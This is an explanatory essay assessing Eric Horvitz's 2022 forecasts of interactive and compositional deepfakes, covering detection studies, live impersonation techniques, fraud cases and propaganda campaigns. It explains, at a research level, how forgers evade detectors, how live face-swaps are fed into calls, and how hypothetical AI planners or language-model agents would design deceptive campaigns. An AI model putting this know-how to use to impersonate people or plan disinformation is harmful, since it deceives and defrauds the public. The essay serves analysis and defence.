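# Eric Horvitz's "On the Horizon": Interactive and Compositional Deepfakes

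## The 2022 paper and its premise that fakes will become undetectable

A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with AI to show people or events falsely but realistically. The word combines "deep learning", the machine-learning method behind most of the software, and "fake". Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, predicted two new kinds of deepfake in his nine-page essay *On the Horizon* (2022). An interactive deepfake impersonates a real person live and responds to the people it is talking to. A compositional deepfake is a planned set of fakes, spread over time and combined with real or staged events to support a single false story, which Horvitz called a synthetic history.

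Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "deepfake". *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2022) applied the word to anything that falsely represents reality and that an algorithm produced with little human supervision. Wikipedia's article at the time covered only images and videos in which one person's likeness replaces another's. That narrower definition fits the tools of 2022 fairly well. Free, open-source programs could put one person's face on another's body in a video, and voice-cloning software could imitate a speaker from a few samples. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in its coverage of the essay that deepfake systems still did little more than swap faces. The fakes in circulation were mostly single items, such as a video during the war in Ukraine in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to call for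 surrender.

Horvitz posted the essay on the preprint server arXiv on 5 September 2022. It came out that November in the proceedings of the International Conference on Multimodal Interaction (ICMI), a meeting for researchers who build systems that combine speech, vision and gesture. It appeared under "Blue Sky Ideas", the conference's heading for speculative work. Horvitz ran no experiment for it. His predictions are hard to prove wrong because he attached no dates or probabilities to them, so readers can only judge how much of what he predicted has happened and whether he gave good reasons for expecting it.

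### Horvitz's stake and the Senate testimony

Horvitz had a stake in the problem. He led a Microsoft Research team that devised and prototyped a way to certify authentic media, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report he co-wrote. The technique, content provenance, gives a file a verifiable record of its origin and edits. *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (Horvitz, Jenks and Young, 2026) dates the first prototype to 2019. In 2021 Microsoft co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains an open standard for such records. By February 2026, more than 6,000 members and affiliates supported the standard.

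Few forecasters know the subject as well as Horvitz. But he and his employer have an interest in the prediction that fakes will become undetectable, because the case for certifying real media gets stronger as fakes get harder to spot.

Horvitz had presented the essay's ideas four months earlier, on 3 May 2022, when he testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee. Most of his written statement, *Applications for artificial intelligence in Department of Defense cyber missions*, is about AI in hacking and in the defence against it. In the last part, on propaganda, he told the senators to expect "the persuasive interleaving of deepfakes with unfolding events in the world". He also expected live impostors in teleconferences, guided by a human controller. "Looking further out", he wrote, synthetic people might hold persuasive conversations on their own.

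"On the Horizon" added the terms "interactive deepfakes" and "compositional deepfakes", worked scenarios, and a hypothetical planning system that Horvitz called adversarial generative explanation (AGE). The system would search for the most persuasive false explanation of events and plan the fakes to support it.

In the same testimony, Horvitz urged the Defense Department to adopt provenance standards. He said his team had started work on them because it had concluded that in the long term neither people nor AI would reliably tell fact from AI-generated fiction. His stake in the standards is a reason to check that conclusion, but not a reason to dismiss it.

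### The argument from adversarial training

Horvitz bases that pessimism on how generative adversarial networks (GANs) work. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real photograph or one made by the generator, and estimates the probability that it is real.

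Training alternates between the two networks. First the training program adjusts the discriminator so that its outputs move towards 1 for photographs and towards 0 for generated images. Then it adjusts the generator so that the discriminator's outputs for generated images go up. Early on, the generator produces little more than noise, and the discriminator separates the images easily. After many thousands of rounds, the discriminator gives generated images about the same scores as photographs. Developers can then keep only the generator.

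Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out where this leads in the ideal case. If p(x) is the probability of an image x among real photographs and q(x) is its probability among generated ones, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The generator does best when q equals p, which makes the output 1/2 for every image. Neither the discriminator nor anyone else can then do better than guess, because each image is equally probable among real photographs and generated ones.

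A deepfake generator is trained against a detector and improves by getting past it. Horvitz reasoned that if this training ends with the detector unable to identify the fakes, then neither recognition software nor people will reliably identify them.

In the ideal case, the generator would defeat every detector, but real training teaches it to defeat only the discriminator. The discriminator is a network of limited size, trained on a limited number of photographs, and training does not push the generator to remove flaws it overlooks. For example, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found abnormal skin patterns in more than half of the faces they inspected from StyleGAN3, a well-known GAN. These were often tiny oval or diamond-shaped textures that become obvious under magnification.

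Many later generators do not train against a detector. Diffusion models, which took over much of image and video generation, learn to remove noise from images step by step, although some developers still use a discriminator for part of the training. This weakens Horvitz's argument, but perhaps not its conclusion. A diffusion model is also trained to match the statistics of real images, and one that matched them exactly would be just as impossible to detect. How close current generators come to that has to be measured.

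### How well people and software spot recorded fakes

Around the time of the essay, Bray and colleagues showed 280 people faces, some real and some from StyleGAN2, an earlier GAN. Participants labelled 62% of the faces correctly, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

Four years later, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested people and software on the same recent videos. They collected 271 real clips of one person speaking in public, in settings such as press briefings and studio interviews, and used seven current video generators to make 2,420 synthetic counterparts. Each clip was silent and lasted five seconds. About 118 students, mostly from technical universities, completed 232 sessions of 30 clips. A third of the clips in each session came from DF26 and the rest from two other collections, made up largely of swapped or animated faces. The students recognised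 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the other collections. They recognised about three-quarters of the real clips in all three collections.

Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance, which understates how well the students did. They called only 24.0% of the real DF26 clips fake, so they could clearly tell some fakes from real footage. Their scores on real and fake clips average about 64%, which is poor but better than guessing. Results also varied widely by generator. The students caught 76.5% of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% when LTX 2.3, an open-source model, animated the first frame of a real video. That is almost exactly the rate at which they mistook real clips for fakes, so they could not distinguish the LTX clips from real footage.

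Nine published detectors also did badly on DF26. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real clip, so 50% is no better than guessing. The nine scored between 44% and 70% there, but had scored between 76% and 94% on one of the other collections.

All nine detectors had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of them on clips from a single open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its score rose to at least 93% on clips from three commercial generators not used in the retraining. On a fourth it stayed at about 70%, and retraining on either of two other generators left the average almost unchanged or lowered it. It probably helped the retrained detector that its training and test clips came through the same production process. Even so, the fakes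 evidently still carried traces that the old training data had not prepared the detectors to find. Even before any retraining, the LTX clips that the students could not tell from real ones were among the easier ones for three of the detectors.

With still images, by contrast, one study found that newer fakes were not harder to spot. Guo and colleagues showed 524 people real photographs mixed with faces from one of five generators. Before any training, participants who saw single images were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, 75% to 82% with OpenAI's GPT-5, and 88% to 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the overly polished, idealised look of the recent images, which untrained people notice.

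The faces from adversarial training were the hardest to detect, but this isn't clear support for Horvitz because the comparison was uneven. StyleGAN2 produces only faces, and it learned from the same photo collection that supplied the real images in the test. The other two are general-purpose systems that worked from written prompts. A determined forger would also keep trying after the first glossy result.

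Familiarity with a generator helps people as well as software. People's accuracy on single images rose from 82% to 94% after a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions about the flaws in GPT-5's faces. Outside an experiment, however, people aren't told which generator made a picture, and they feel little extra doubt when judging a fake. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) judged 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes correctly, and were equally confident about both.

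Software does much better than people when the fakes resemble its training data. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites earlier measurements on one set of audiovisual clips, in which detectors reached 87.5% to 97.5% and people averaged 63.3%. Young, Horvitz and colleagues speculate that good proprietary detectors reach roughly 95% on known generators if nobody has altered the media to deceive them. Even at that rate, most alarms would be false if fakes were rare. If one video in a hundred were fake and a detector were right 95% of the time on real and fake videos alike, then out of 10,000 videos it would flag 95 fakes and 495 real ones, so fewer than one in six of its alarms would be correct.

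And forgers do alter their media. Someone who can query a detector can change a fake slightly, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat. The detector then serves the same role as the discriminator in a GAN, whatever kind of generator made the fake. This seems a better basis for Horvitz's premise than the one he chose. Young and colleagues cite research in which sophisticated attacks left some detectors catching fewer than 70% of deepfakes, and in some cases fewer than 30%. In their own experiments, attacks on a detector succeeded 41% of the time before the team trained it on the altered images and 2% of the time afterward. They expect such protection to stop only the less sophisticated attackers.

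Fakes in 2026 are therefore not generally undetectable, and a detector trained on recent data can find many that people miss. But Horvitz's claim was about reliable detection, and it largely holds, because neither people nor software can consistently spot fakes made with an unfamiliar generator or by a forger who has tested them beforehand.

### What the essay predicts

All of these measurements concern finished recordings that people or programs examine one at a time. Horvitz's predictions go further, and five of them are definite enough to compare with events:

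- Human operators will impersonate real people live, with a synthetic face and voice, and hold a conversation while doing so.
- Software will do the same without an operator.
- Propagandists will run compositional campaigns, with fakes planned as a series and tied to real or staged events. In January 2026 Young and colleagues still wrote about these in the future tense.
- AGE systems may one day plan such campaigns. Horvitz was more tentative here, and noted that people could also construct synthetic histories by hand.
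- Without countermeasures, both kinds of deepfake will bring society closer to what he called a post-epistemic world, in which nobody can tell fact from fiction.

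## Interactive deepfakes: impersonating a person live

A live impostor needs a face and voice that react within a fraction of a second, and someone or something has to decide what the impostor says and does. Horvitz argued that by 2022 researchers had built most of the technology for the face and voice. He expected human operators to make the decisions at first and software to take over more of them later.

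### From the operator to the victim's screen

The earliest system Horvitz cites is *Face2Face* (2016), by Justus Thies, Michael Zollhöfer and colleagues. An operator sat in front of a camera, and software on an ordinary PC transferred the operator's expressions and mouth movements to another person's face in a video. Some demonstrations used the faces of well-known politicians.

The software represents a face with a 3D model controlled by a few hundred numbers. In a version Thies used later, 100 numbers set the shape of the face, 100 the colouring of the skin and 76 the expression. For each frame, the software finds the numbers that make the model look most like the operator, and it does the same for the person in the video. It then combines the operator's expression with the other person's shape and colouring, and draws the resulting face into the video. The model does not cover the inside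 of the mouth, so the software takes that from existing footage of the other person.

Voice conversion does something similar for sound, keeping the operator's words and timing but changing the voice to the target's. Horvitz pointed out that researchers had demonstrated this in real time more than a decade earlier.

The lips then have to match the new voice. Horvitz's example is neural voice puppetry, a method that animates a face from sound alone. The version that Thies, Elgharib and colleagues (2019) built for *Neural Voice Puppetry* has four steps:

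1. A speech-recognition network converts each 20 milliseconds of audio into scores for the letters the speaker may be pronouncing.
2. Another network takes 16 of these slices, centred on the current video frame, and predicts 32 numbers that describe the expression. It then smooths the numbers across eight neighbouring frames.
3. A conversion table specific to the target turns the 32 numbers into settings for a 3D model of the target's face.
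4. Two more networks draw the lower part of the face and blend it into existing video of the target.

The method needs only two to three minutes of video of the target. An earlier system that animated Barack Obama from sound needed 17 hours.

Thies and colleagues give less than 2 milliseconds for predicting the expression, 2 for the 3D model and about 5 for drawing the final image, or roughly 9 in total. Horvitz mistakenly wrote that the whole process, from audio features to finished image, took 5 milliseconds on an Nvidia 1080 Ti, a graphics card for home computers. The difference is too small to matter, because the researchers' videos ran at 25 frames per second, which leaves 40 milliseconds for each frame.

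Computing time is only part of the delay. The network uses sound from before and after each frame, so it has to wait for about 0.16 seconds of further audio. The smoothing needs up to four later frames, which adds another 0.16 seconds. A live impostor built exactly this way would lag about a third of a second behind the operator, on top of the usual delay of a video call. An automated impostor would be less affected by this lag, because text-to-speech software has the audio before it plays it. The method also takes the target's head movements from the old video, so the impostor couldn't turn towards someone who had just spoken.

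Face-swapping tools avoid most of this by instead putting the target's face on the operator's moving head, so the head and lips already follow the operator. One public photo of the target and a consumer graphics card are enough, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026). The operator feeds the result into the call through a virtual camera, a program that video-call software accepts as a webcam.

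The researchers ran 108 live sessions with six people. Some sessions were genuine, and others used a swapped face. The impostors took on 24 identities using the tools DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. The study tested automated checks, not human judgement, so it shows how little equipment a live impostor needs but not how many people would be fooled. Unusual head positions, or a hand in front of the face, can still expose errors.

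Swapping only the face leaves the impostor's own room visible. Horvitz suggested that an impostor could copy the target's usual background and use an audio generator such as WaveNet to add matching background noise.

### Who controls the impostor

A human operator can respond to anything that comes up in the conversation, but each impersonation then requires a person for the whole call. Horvitz thought automation would allow impersonation on a larger scale.

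The simplest automated impostor in Horvitz's essay mostly listens. Software analyses the other people on the call and makes the impostor nod, laugh or applaud along with them, and look where they look. It also produces the usual greetings and goodbyes. With basic dialogue skills, it could respond to particular triggers, such as a call for a vote or a request for an opinion.

Horvitz also described "mixed-initiative" control, in which software handles the nodding and smiling while a human operator stands by. If the conversation becomes complicated or the other participants seem confused, the software alerts the operator, who takes over. One operator could presumably cover several calls this way.

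An automated impostor that speaks also has to detect when to speak. A pause in a call between two people usually means it is the other person's turn, but in a meeting of six, the speaker may be thinking, the question may have been for someone else, or a third person may be about to answer.

Horvitz published work on conversational turn-taking with Dan Bohus in 2011. An automated participant has to estimate who is speaking, whom they are addressing and whether they are about to give up the floor. It has to act before it can be sure, because waiting for more evidence leaves an awkward silence, but if it speaks too early, it interrupts. People make these judgements in a fraction of a second and often get them wrong, which gives an impostor some room for error.

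In Horvitz's meeting scenario, an impostor replaces a participant just long enough to agree to a proposal or vote on it, and the others don't notice the switch. Because the impostor only has to agree or vote, the attacker avoids most of the difficulty of impersonating someone live. Horvitz doesn't explain how the attacker would get the real participant out of the way.

His other scenarios involve political leaders. In one, a leader appears to be injured during a call. The software adds an explosion in the background and times the leader's reaction to match. In another, a leader who has died appears to the public to be alive and in command. A recording might be enough for a broadcast, but a live conversation would be much more convincing to anyone who asked for proof that the leader was alive.

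### Cases that used recordings or brief appearances

Most of the cases reported since then have been about money. How well each one fits the prediction depends on whether the fake responded live, whether it copied a real person, and who controlled it.

The best-known case of deepfake impersonation was not live. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then sent the scammers HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Arup confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the scammers had used fake voices and images.

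Baron Chan, a senior Hong Kong police officer, said everyone in the meeting except the victim was fake. But according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), he also said that the scammers had prerecorded the videos using YouTube footage of the executives, and that the fakes held no dialogue with the victim. This fits the victim's memory of the meeting, as reported by The Standard, that the supposed finance chief spent most of it giving instructions and ended it in a hurry.

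Later accounts often omit this detail. PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting* describes the scammers as running the fake meeting "in real time", and *Not All Challenges Are Equal* cites the case as evidence of the threat from live face swaps. The police account is better evidence because it comes from the investigators. It also suggests that scammers don't need interaction if they choose the right victim. An employee who expects orders from a superior may not find it strange that the superior does all the talking.

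A Singapore fraud in 2026 looked more interactive. Scammers invited the victim to an online meeting with supposed government officials. The meeting included briefings on the Strait of Hormuz and ended with a deepfake of the prime minister, who acknowledged the victim's presence. The victim transferred S$4.9 million before discovering the fraud on 14 May, Fintech News Singapore reported.

The personal mention does not prove that the fake was live, because the scammers knew whom they had invited and could have recorded it beforehand. The police later released the footage, and FrankonFraud's *This $4.9 Million AI Deepfake Zoom Call Is Wild* noted that the speech was out of sync with the lips and that all the voices seemed to come from one account. That would fit either a recording or a single operator playing every part.

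In a campaign called FaceStealer, North Korean hackers took over people's accounts and invited their contacts to video meetings. The contacts saw either old webcam footage of someone they knew or a deepfake of a prominent person in the cryptocurrency industry. Within a few seconds, they got a message that their audio wasn't working, with a link to a supposed fix that installed malware. The hackers stole more than $400 million in 18 months, according to CyberSec24's *FBI Seizes Deepfake Video-Call Crypto Theft Network* (2026). The campaign resembles Horvitz's meeting scenario in that the impostor had to pass as the real person only briefly.

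### Cases that were probably live

A fraud in the northern Chinese city of Baotou came closer to the prediction seven months after Horvitz posted his essay. On 20 April 2023, a businessman named Guo received a WeChat video call from someone who looked and sounded like his friend. Police told Reuters that the caller had used face-swapping software (*‘Deepfake’ scam in China fans worries over AI-driven fraud*).

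Guo sent 4.3 million yuan, about $622,000, from his company's account. He told local media that he had relaxed after seeing the face and hearing the voice, Sixth Tone reported. The bank helped police stop 3.37 million yuan of the transfer, according to China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023). The fake copied a real person, but it could have been a short recording rather than an interactive deepfake. A one-to-one call with a friend would normally involve some conversation, but the published accounts don't describe what the two said.

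In September 2024, Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with someone who appeared to be Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller, whose voice and appearance matched Kuleba's, asked about the coming US election and whether Cardin supported giving Ukraine long-range missiles. Cardin found the questions out of character and ended the call.

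Officials said only that the caller had "probably" used a deepfake, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Nobody had publicly identified the caller, although Kuleba said he was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters were responsible. This is the best political example of what Horvitz predicted, with a live impostor, a real person's likeness and very probably a human operator. The face and voice were good enough, but the deception failed because of what the impostor said.

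An American indictment describes live impersonation on a much larger scale. In November 2026, the US Department of Justice announced charges against three men over the theft of $129 million in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors use "super intelligence" to mean the imitation technology, not AI that surpasses people.

CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that prosecutors allege the men targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. A caller with the voice or image of the chief executive would ask an employee for help with a confidential deal. The employee then had to contact lawyers at a large firm, who were also impostors, and one of them explained where to send the money.

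One of the accused, Jacob Soall, allegedly played most of the lawyers himself. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, he kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" for persuading victims not to talk to their colleagues. The script is good evidence that a person, not software, ran at least those conversations.

No court has yet tested the allegations. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the announcement does not name the tools or explain how the imitation worked. Many of the calls may have used only a cloned voice, which is easier to produce live than a face.

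Some live deepfakes do not imitate a specific person. In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a ring that had taken more than $46 million through a fake cryptocurrency platform. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) reports that the victims had video calls with a woman whose face was AI-generated. She had first contacted them by pretending to text a wrong number, so the scammers did not need to imitate anyone the victims knew. Such calls show that criminals can use a synthetic face in conversation, but they are not the impersonation that Horvitz described.

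### What the FBI's figures count

Nobody publishes a reliable count of live impersonations. News reports most often quote a figure from the FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2025, the first to include a section on AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

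Those figures cover far more than live impersonation. Investment scams account for $632 million, or about 70% of the losses, and many of them rely on recorded videos in which a celebrity or executive appears to endorse a product. The FBI did not separate recorded fakes from live ones.

The total could be too low, because victims who never realised that a voice or face was synthetic would not have mentioned AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI said the figures might be understated. The total could also be too high, because victims who mentioned AI may only have suspected it.

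Even taken at face value, the AI losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion total that PPC Land gives for the year. The average loss per AI complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. That doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative, because victims lose a lot to investment scams with or without it.

### Automated impostors in 2026

Police and prosecutors did not say in any of these cases that software had held the conversation by itself. But deciding what to say, which looked like the hardest part to automate in 2022, has become much easier to automate. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months after Horvitz posted his essay. He had imagined an impostor with rudimentary dialogue that reacted to a few triggers, whereas a current language model can answer almost any question, and other software can speak the answer in a cloned voice.

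Live impersonation is easier by telephone because the software doesn't have to generate a face and, with only two people on the line, rarely has to work out whose turn it is to speak. Companies already use automated agents to make and answer ordinary calls.

In July 2026, Reality Defender warned that AI callers could pass as genuine customers and tie up a company's support lines (McConvey, 2026, *The agentic caller always rings at scale*). Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits from such warnings. Passing as just any customer is also easier than convincing Guo that he is talking to his friend.

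Independent tests of that harder task would have to measure the conversation as well as the voice and face. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that recognising synthetic media and preventing deception are different problems. It proposes judging calls partly by whether the caller's requests are legitimate, whether the conversation makes sense, and whether the caller uses known persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority. An automated impostor with a flawless face could still fail as the false Kuleba did, by asking questions the real person would not ask.

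## Compositional deepfakes: building a false history

The propagandist behind a compositional deepfake wants a large audience to accept a false account of events, whereas a live impostor has to fool only a few people for the length of a call. But the propagandist may have months or years to prepare. No single fake has to support the whole account, since each one fills a gap in a story otherwise made up of real events that anyone can check.

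### The timeline

Horvitz illustrates the method with a timeline that begins with two real events. The propagandist makes two fakes and dates them between those events, so that the first event appears to have led to the second. The propagandist then completes the story by staging a real-world event that looks like confirmation to anyone who has accepted the fakes. The propagandist also watches how the public reacts and can add more fakes or staged events anywhere on the timeline, including in the past.

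The Atlantic's *Conspiracy Theories Have a New Best Friend* (2023), for which the magazine interviewed Horvitz, uses bird flu as an example. At the time, the virus was not spreading from person to person. A propagandist could use AI to produce stories about Chinese, Pentagon or World Health Organization laboratories tinkering with it, backdate them to different times, and add fake leaked documents, recordings and expert comments. If the virus later began to spread between people, the propagandist would already have an explanation and a long trail of apparent evidence for it. The example has no staged event, because a real pandemic would complete the story.

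Horvitz thought such a story could explain events more convincingly than the truth. This is plausible, since a true account often includes coincidences and unanswered questions that someone inventing a story can leave out. He also cited researchers who suggest that people are more likely to believe in conspiracies when they think their society is in crisis.

Producing a consistent set of fakes no longer takes a large organisation. *The Rise of Artificial History* (Forman and Neikrie, 2024) describes a YouTube user called Epentibi who makes newsreels and documentaries from a world in which Nazi Germany won the Second World War. Some use the voice of Walter Cronkite, the American newsreader. Epentibi's clips are fan fiction for a video game and aren't meant to deceive anyone, but a propagandist could make a false archive in the same way.

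### Pre-positioning and the biolabs claim

Anyone who finds the original upload of a backdated recording can see that it first appeared after the events it supposedly explains. Pre-positioning avoids this problem because the propagandist publishes the false material somewhere obscure in advance and draws attention to it later. A sceptic who checks the upload date will find that the date is genuine.

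The propagandist then has to guess what will happen. Horvitz suggested that one could post several versions, promote whichever fits what happens, and delete the others. This resembles an old betting fraud in which a tipster sends different predictions to different people, then contacts only those who received the correct one.

Horvitz's real-world example is a false claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine*, a report from June 2022, traces it to a video uploaded to YouTube on 29 November 2021. Few people noticed the video for months. On 24 February 2022, as Russian tanks crossed the border, ten news sites under Russian control or influence simultaneously published stories that cited "last year's report". Within two weeks, more than 300 Russian-sponsored websites had promoted the claim.

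Horvitz wrote that the video belonged to a Russian television series, while Microsoft describes it as an episode of a regular English-language show by an American living in Moscow. Either way, the claim came from a programme rather than a deepfake, so the example illustrates the tactic but not the technology. How much of the campaign was planned is also uncertain. Microsoft treats the upload as the first step, but the dates would also fit if Russian outlets had searched in February for something old to cite.

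A second case in the Microsoft report has a clearer link between the claim and the event. On 7 March 2022, Russia's mission to the United Nations published a claim that a maternity hospital in Mariupol was empty and in military use. Russian forces bombed the hospital two days later. When UN officials expressed concern, a Russian representative called it "fake news" and pointed to the earlier statement. This time the same government made the false claim and caused the event, as would happen in Horvitz's timeline.

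The tactic is much older than AI. In July 1983 an obscure Indian newspaper, The Patriot, printed an anonymous letter claiming that American military experiments had caused AIDS. Investigators later attributed the letter to the KGB, the Soviet security service. It became part of what Microsoft calls one of the most effective foreign influence operations in history.

### Tailored versions and short operations

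Horvitz expected propagandists to tell different groups different stories. They could test each story on a small part of its audience before releasing it widely, much as online shops test changes to their websites.

Russian media already did some of this without deepfakes. Microsoft compared the most-read Russian and English stories about COVID-19 measures on the state broadcaster RT. The Russian story suggested that lockdowns and booster shots prevented transmission, while the English one asserted that vaccines failed to curb it. AI makes it easier to write many such versions, but having more versions also makes it more likely that someone will compare them, as Microsoft did.

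Some operations would achieve their aim even if people believed a fake only briefly. Horvitz described attackers who cut off electricity or communications while releasing the fake, so that nobody can check the facts in time. They would also supply an innocent explanation for the outage. Horvitz gave no real example.

### Adversarial generative explanation

People have built false histories by hand for centuries, relying on intuition and experience. Horvitz thought AGE software might one day help them or do the planning itself.

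The user would give an AGE system a set of goals, the relevant events so far, a production budget and a time horizon. The user could also list events that every version of the story must include. The system would then generate alternative false explanations, each with the deepfakes and staged events needed to support it.

The system would then search for the best plan. To score a plan, it would simulate the audience with psychological models and estimate how persuasive the story would be and how well it would serve the goals. Once a campaign began, the system would monitor public reaction and revise the plan.

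Horvitz also imagined a more limited use he called "causal in-painting", after the image-editing technique that fills in part of a picture. The system would suggest a single invented event to make a set of real events look connected.

Horvitz proposed AGE as a hypothesis and did not build such a system. He argued that it was feasible because researchers had already worked on many of its components, including software that reasons about causes, models that predict the everyday consequences of actions, and psychological theories of propaganda.

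The simulated audience looks like the weakest part of an AGE system. A GAN's generator learns to fool only the discriminator it trains against, and an AGE system would similarly find stories that persuade its simulated people. If real people reacted differently, the plan it selected might be no better than an experienced propagandist's guess.

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a research simulator that resembles parts of AGE. Language models play both the propagandists and the public on an artificial social network. The simulated campaign has ten phases, including studying the audience, designing messages, spreading them and adapting. A "manager" reviews progress and can send the propagandists back to an earlier phase.

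Each simulated member of the public has opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. After the person sees a post, the program changes an opinion by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is the post's persuasiveness, as rated by another call to a language model, and γ is the rating model's confidence. The person's trust in the source is τ, their readiness to change is u, and r is a weight that shrinks when they see the same post again. Each topic has its own rate of change, λ, and d is the direction in which the post pushes.

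The researchers ran 13 pairs of simulations for each of two campaigns, with 10,000 members of the public in every run. One run in each pair also had 1,000 propagandist accounts. Compared with the runs without propagandists, the first campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. The second lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

Those are small shifts for a network with one propagandist for every ten members of the public. But they depend on a formula the researchers chose, and Olejnik and colleagues say they are not estimates of real-world persuasion. The simulator also plans ordinary posts and comments, while AGE would plan deepfakes and staged events.

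### The GoLaxy documents

Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Beijing data and AI company, suggest that someone may have tried to build parts of such a system for actual use. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that GoLaxy claimed its "Smart Propaganda System" could influence public opinion for the Chinese government and aim material at individual social media users. The AI Incident Database reproduces the article.

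According to a Lawfare podcast about the documents, the system collected millions of data points a day, built psychological profiles and generated fake personas. The podcast also covered operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public.

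Goldstein and Benson have since released the archive through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. It is 399 pages long, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Outsiders can now examine what GoLaxy wrote, but a company's description of its product is weak evidence of how well it works.

The profiles would correspond to AGE's model of the audience, and the claimed ability to adapt in real time would correspond to AGE's monitoring. A system could have both without doing what distinguishes AGE, which is inventing a history and working out which fakes and staged events would support it.

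### Two campaigns against the forecast

Horvitz's description gives five features to look for in a real campaign. Two campaigns since 2022 come fairly close to matching it. Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that mainly tries to discredit Ukraine, and PRISONBREAK was a network of fake accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

| Feature | Storm-1516 | PRISONBREAK |
|---|---|---|
| Several linked fakes | Yes, in some operations | Yes |
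| Backdating | Partly: fake "leaks" of earlier conversations | Little: mostly old clips presented as new |
| Ties to real events | Yes | Yes, including during an air strike |
| Staged events | Scenes acted for the camera | Possibly, if the operators worked with the Israeli military |
| Revision after feedback | Methods changed, but the reason is unclear | Topics changed with the news |

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, examined 77 Storm-1516 operations from August 2023 to March 2025. The first operation and its sequel read like a small synthetic history. In August 2023, an invented journalist, Mohammed Al-Alawi, claimed that President Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property in an Egyptian resort. In December, a man posing as Al-Alawi's brother said that Ukrainian intelligence had murdered the journalist for revealing the purchase. Egyptian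 newspapers, probably paid to do so, published the story, and Egypt's interior ministry had to deny it.

The second fake gave people a reason to believe the first, as in Horvitz's timeline. But according to VIGINUM, the operation only began using AI-generated faces and voices around February 2024. More than half of the 77 operations probably used recruited performers, for example as whistle-blowers or narrators. One man did street interviews in Paris to support a false story about renaming a bridge after the Red Army. These are staged scenes, but much smaller than the public event in Horvitz's timeline.

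The closest thing to a backdated deepfake appeared on 1 August 2024, less than three weeks after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump. A website linked to Storm-1516 posted three audio files of a supposedly leaked call between Barack Obama and his former adviser David Axelrod that implicated both men in the shooting. The voices were probably synthetic. The fake used an invented earlier conversation to explain a real event.

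Storm-1516 also prepared some of its false witnesses in advance. "Jules Vincent", supposedly a freelance environmental journalist, had an X account dating from 2018. It began posting about ecology 12 days before he released a video accusing Zelensky of planning to bury toxic waste in Ukraine. Other preparations were careless. One video included a forged article from The Independent, a British newspaper, dated after the video's release.

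France publicly condemned Storm-1516 in its Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) still counts it among the most active Russian influence operations.

PRISONBREAK used AI more and timed its fakes more closely to events. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) identified more than 50 of its accounts on X. Its operators created the accounts in 2023 but published 99.5% of the posts from January 2025 onward.

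On 23 June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli aircraft bombed Tehran's Evin Prison between 11:17 and 12:18. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the entrance. Other accounts said they had heard the blasts. At 12:36, after the strikes had ended, the network began urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates. Several international news organisations republished the video as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

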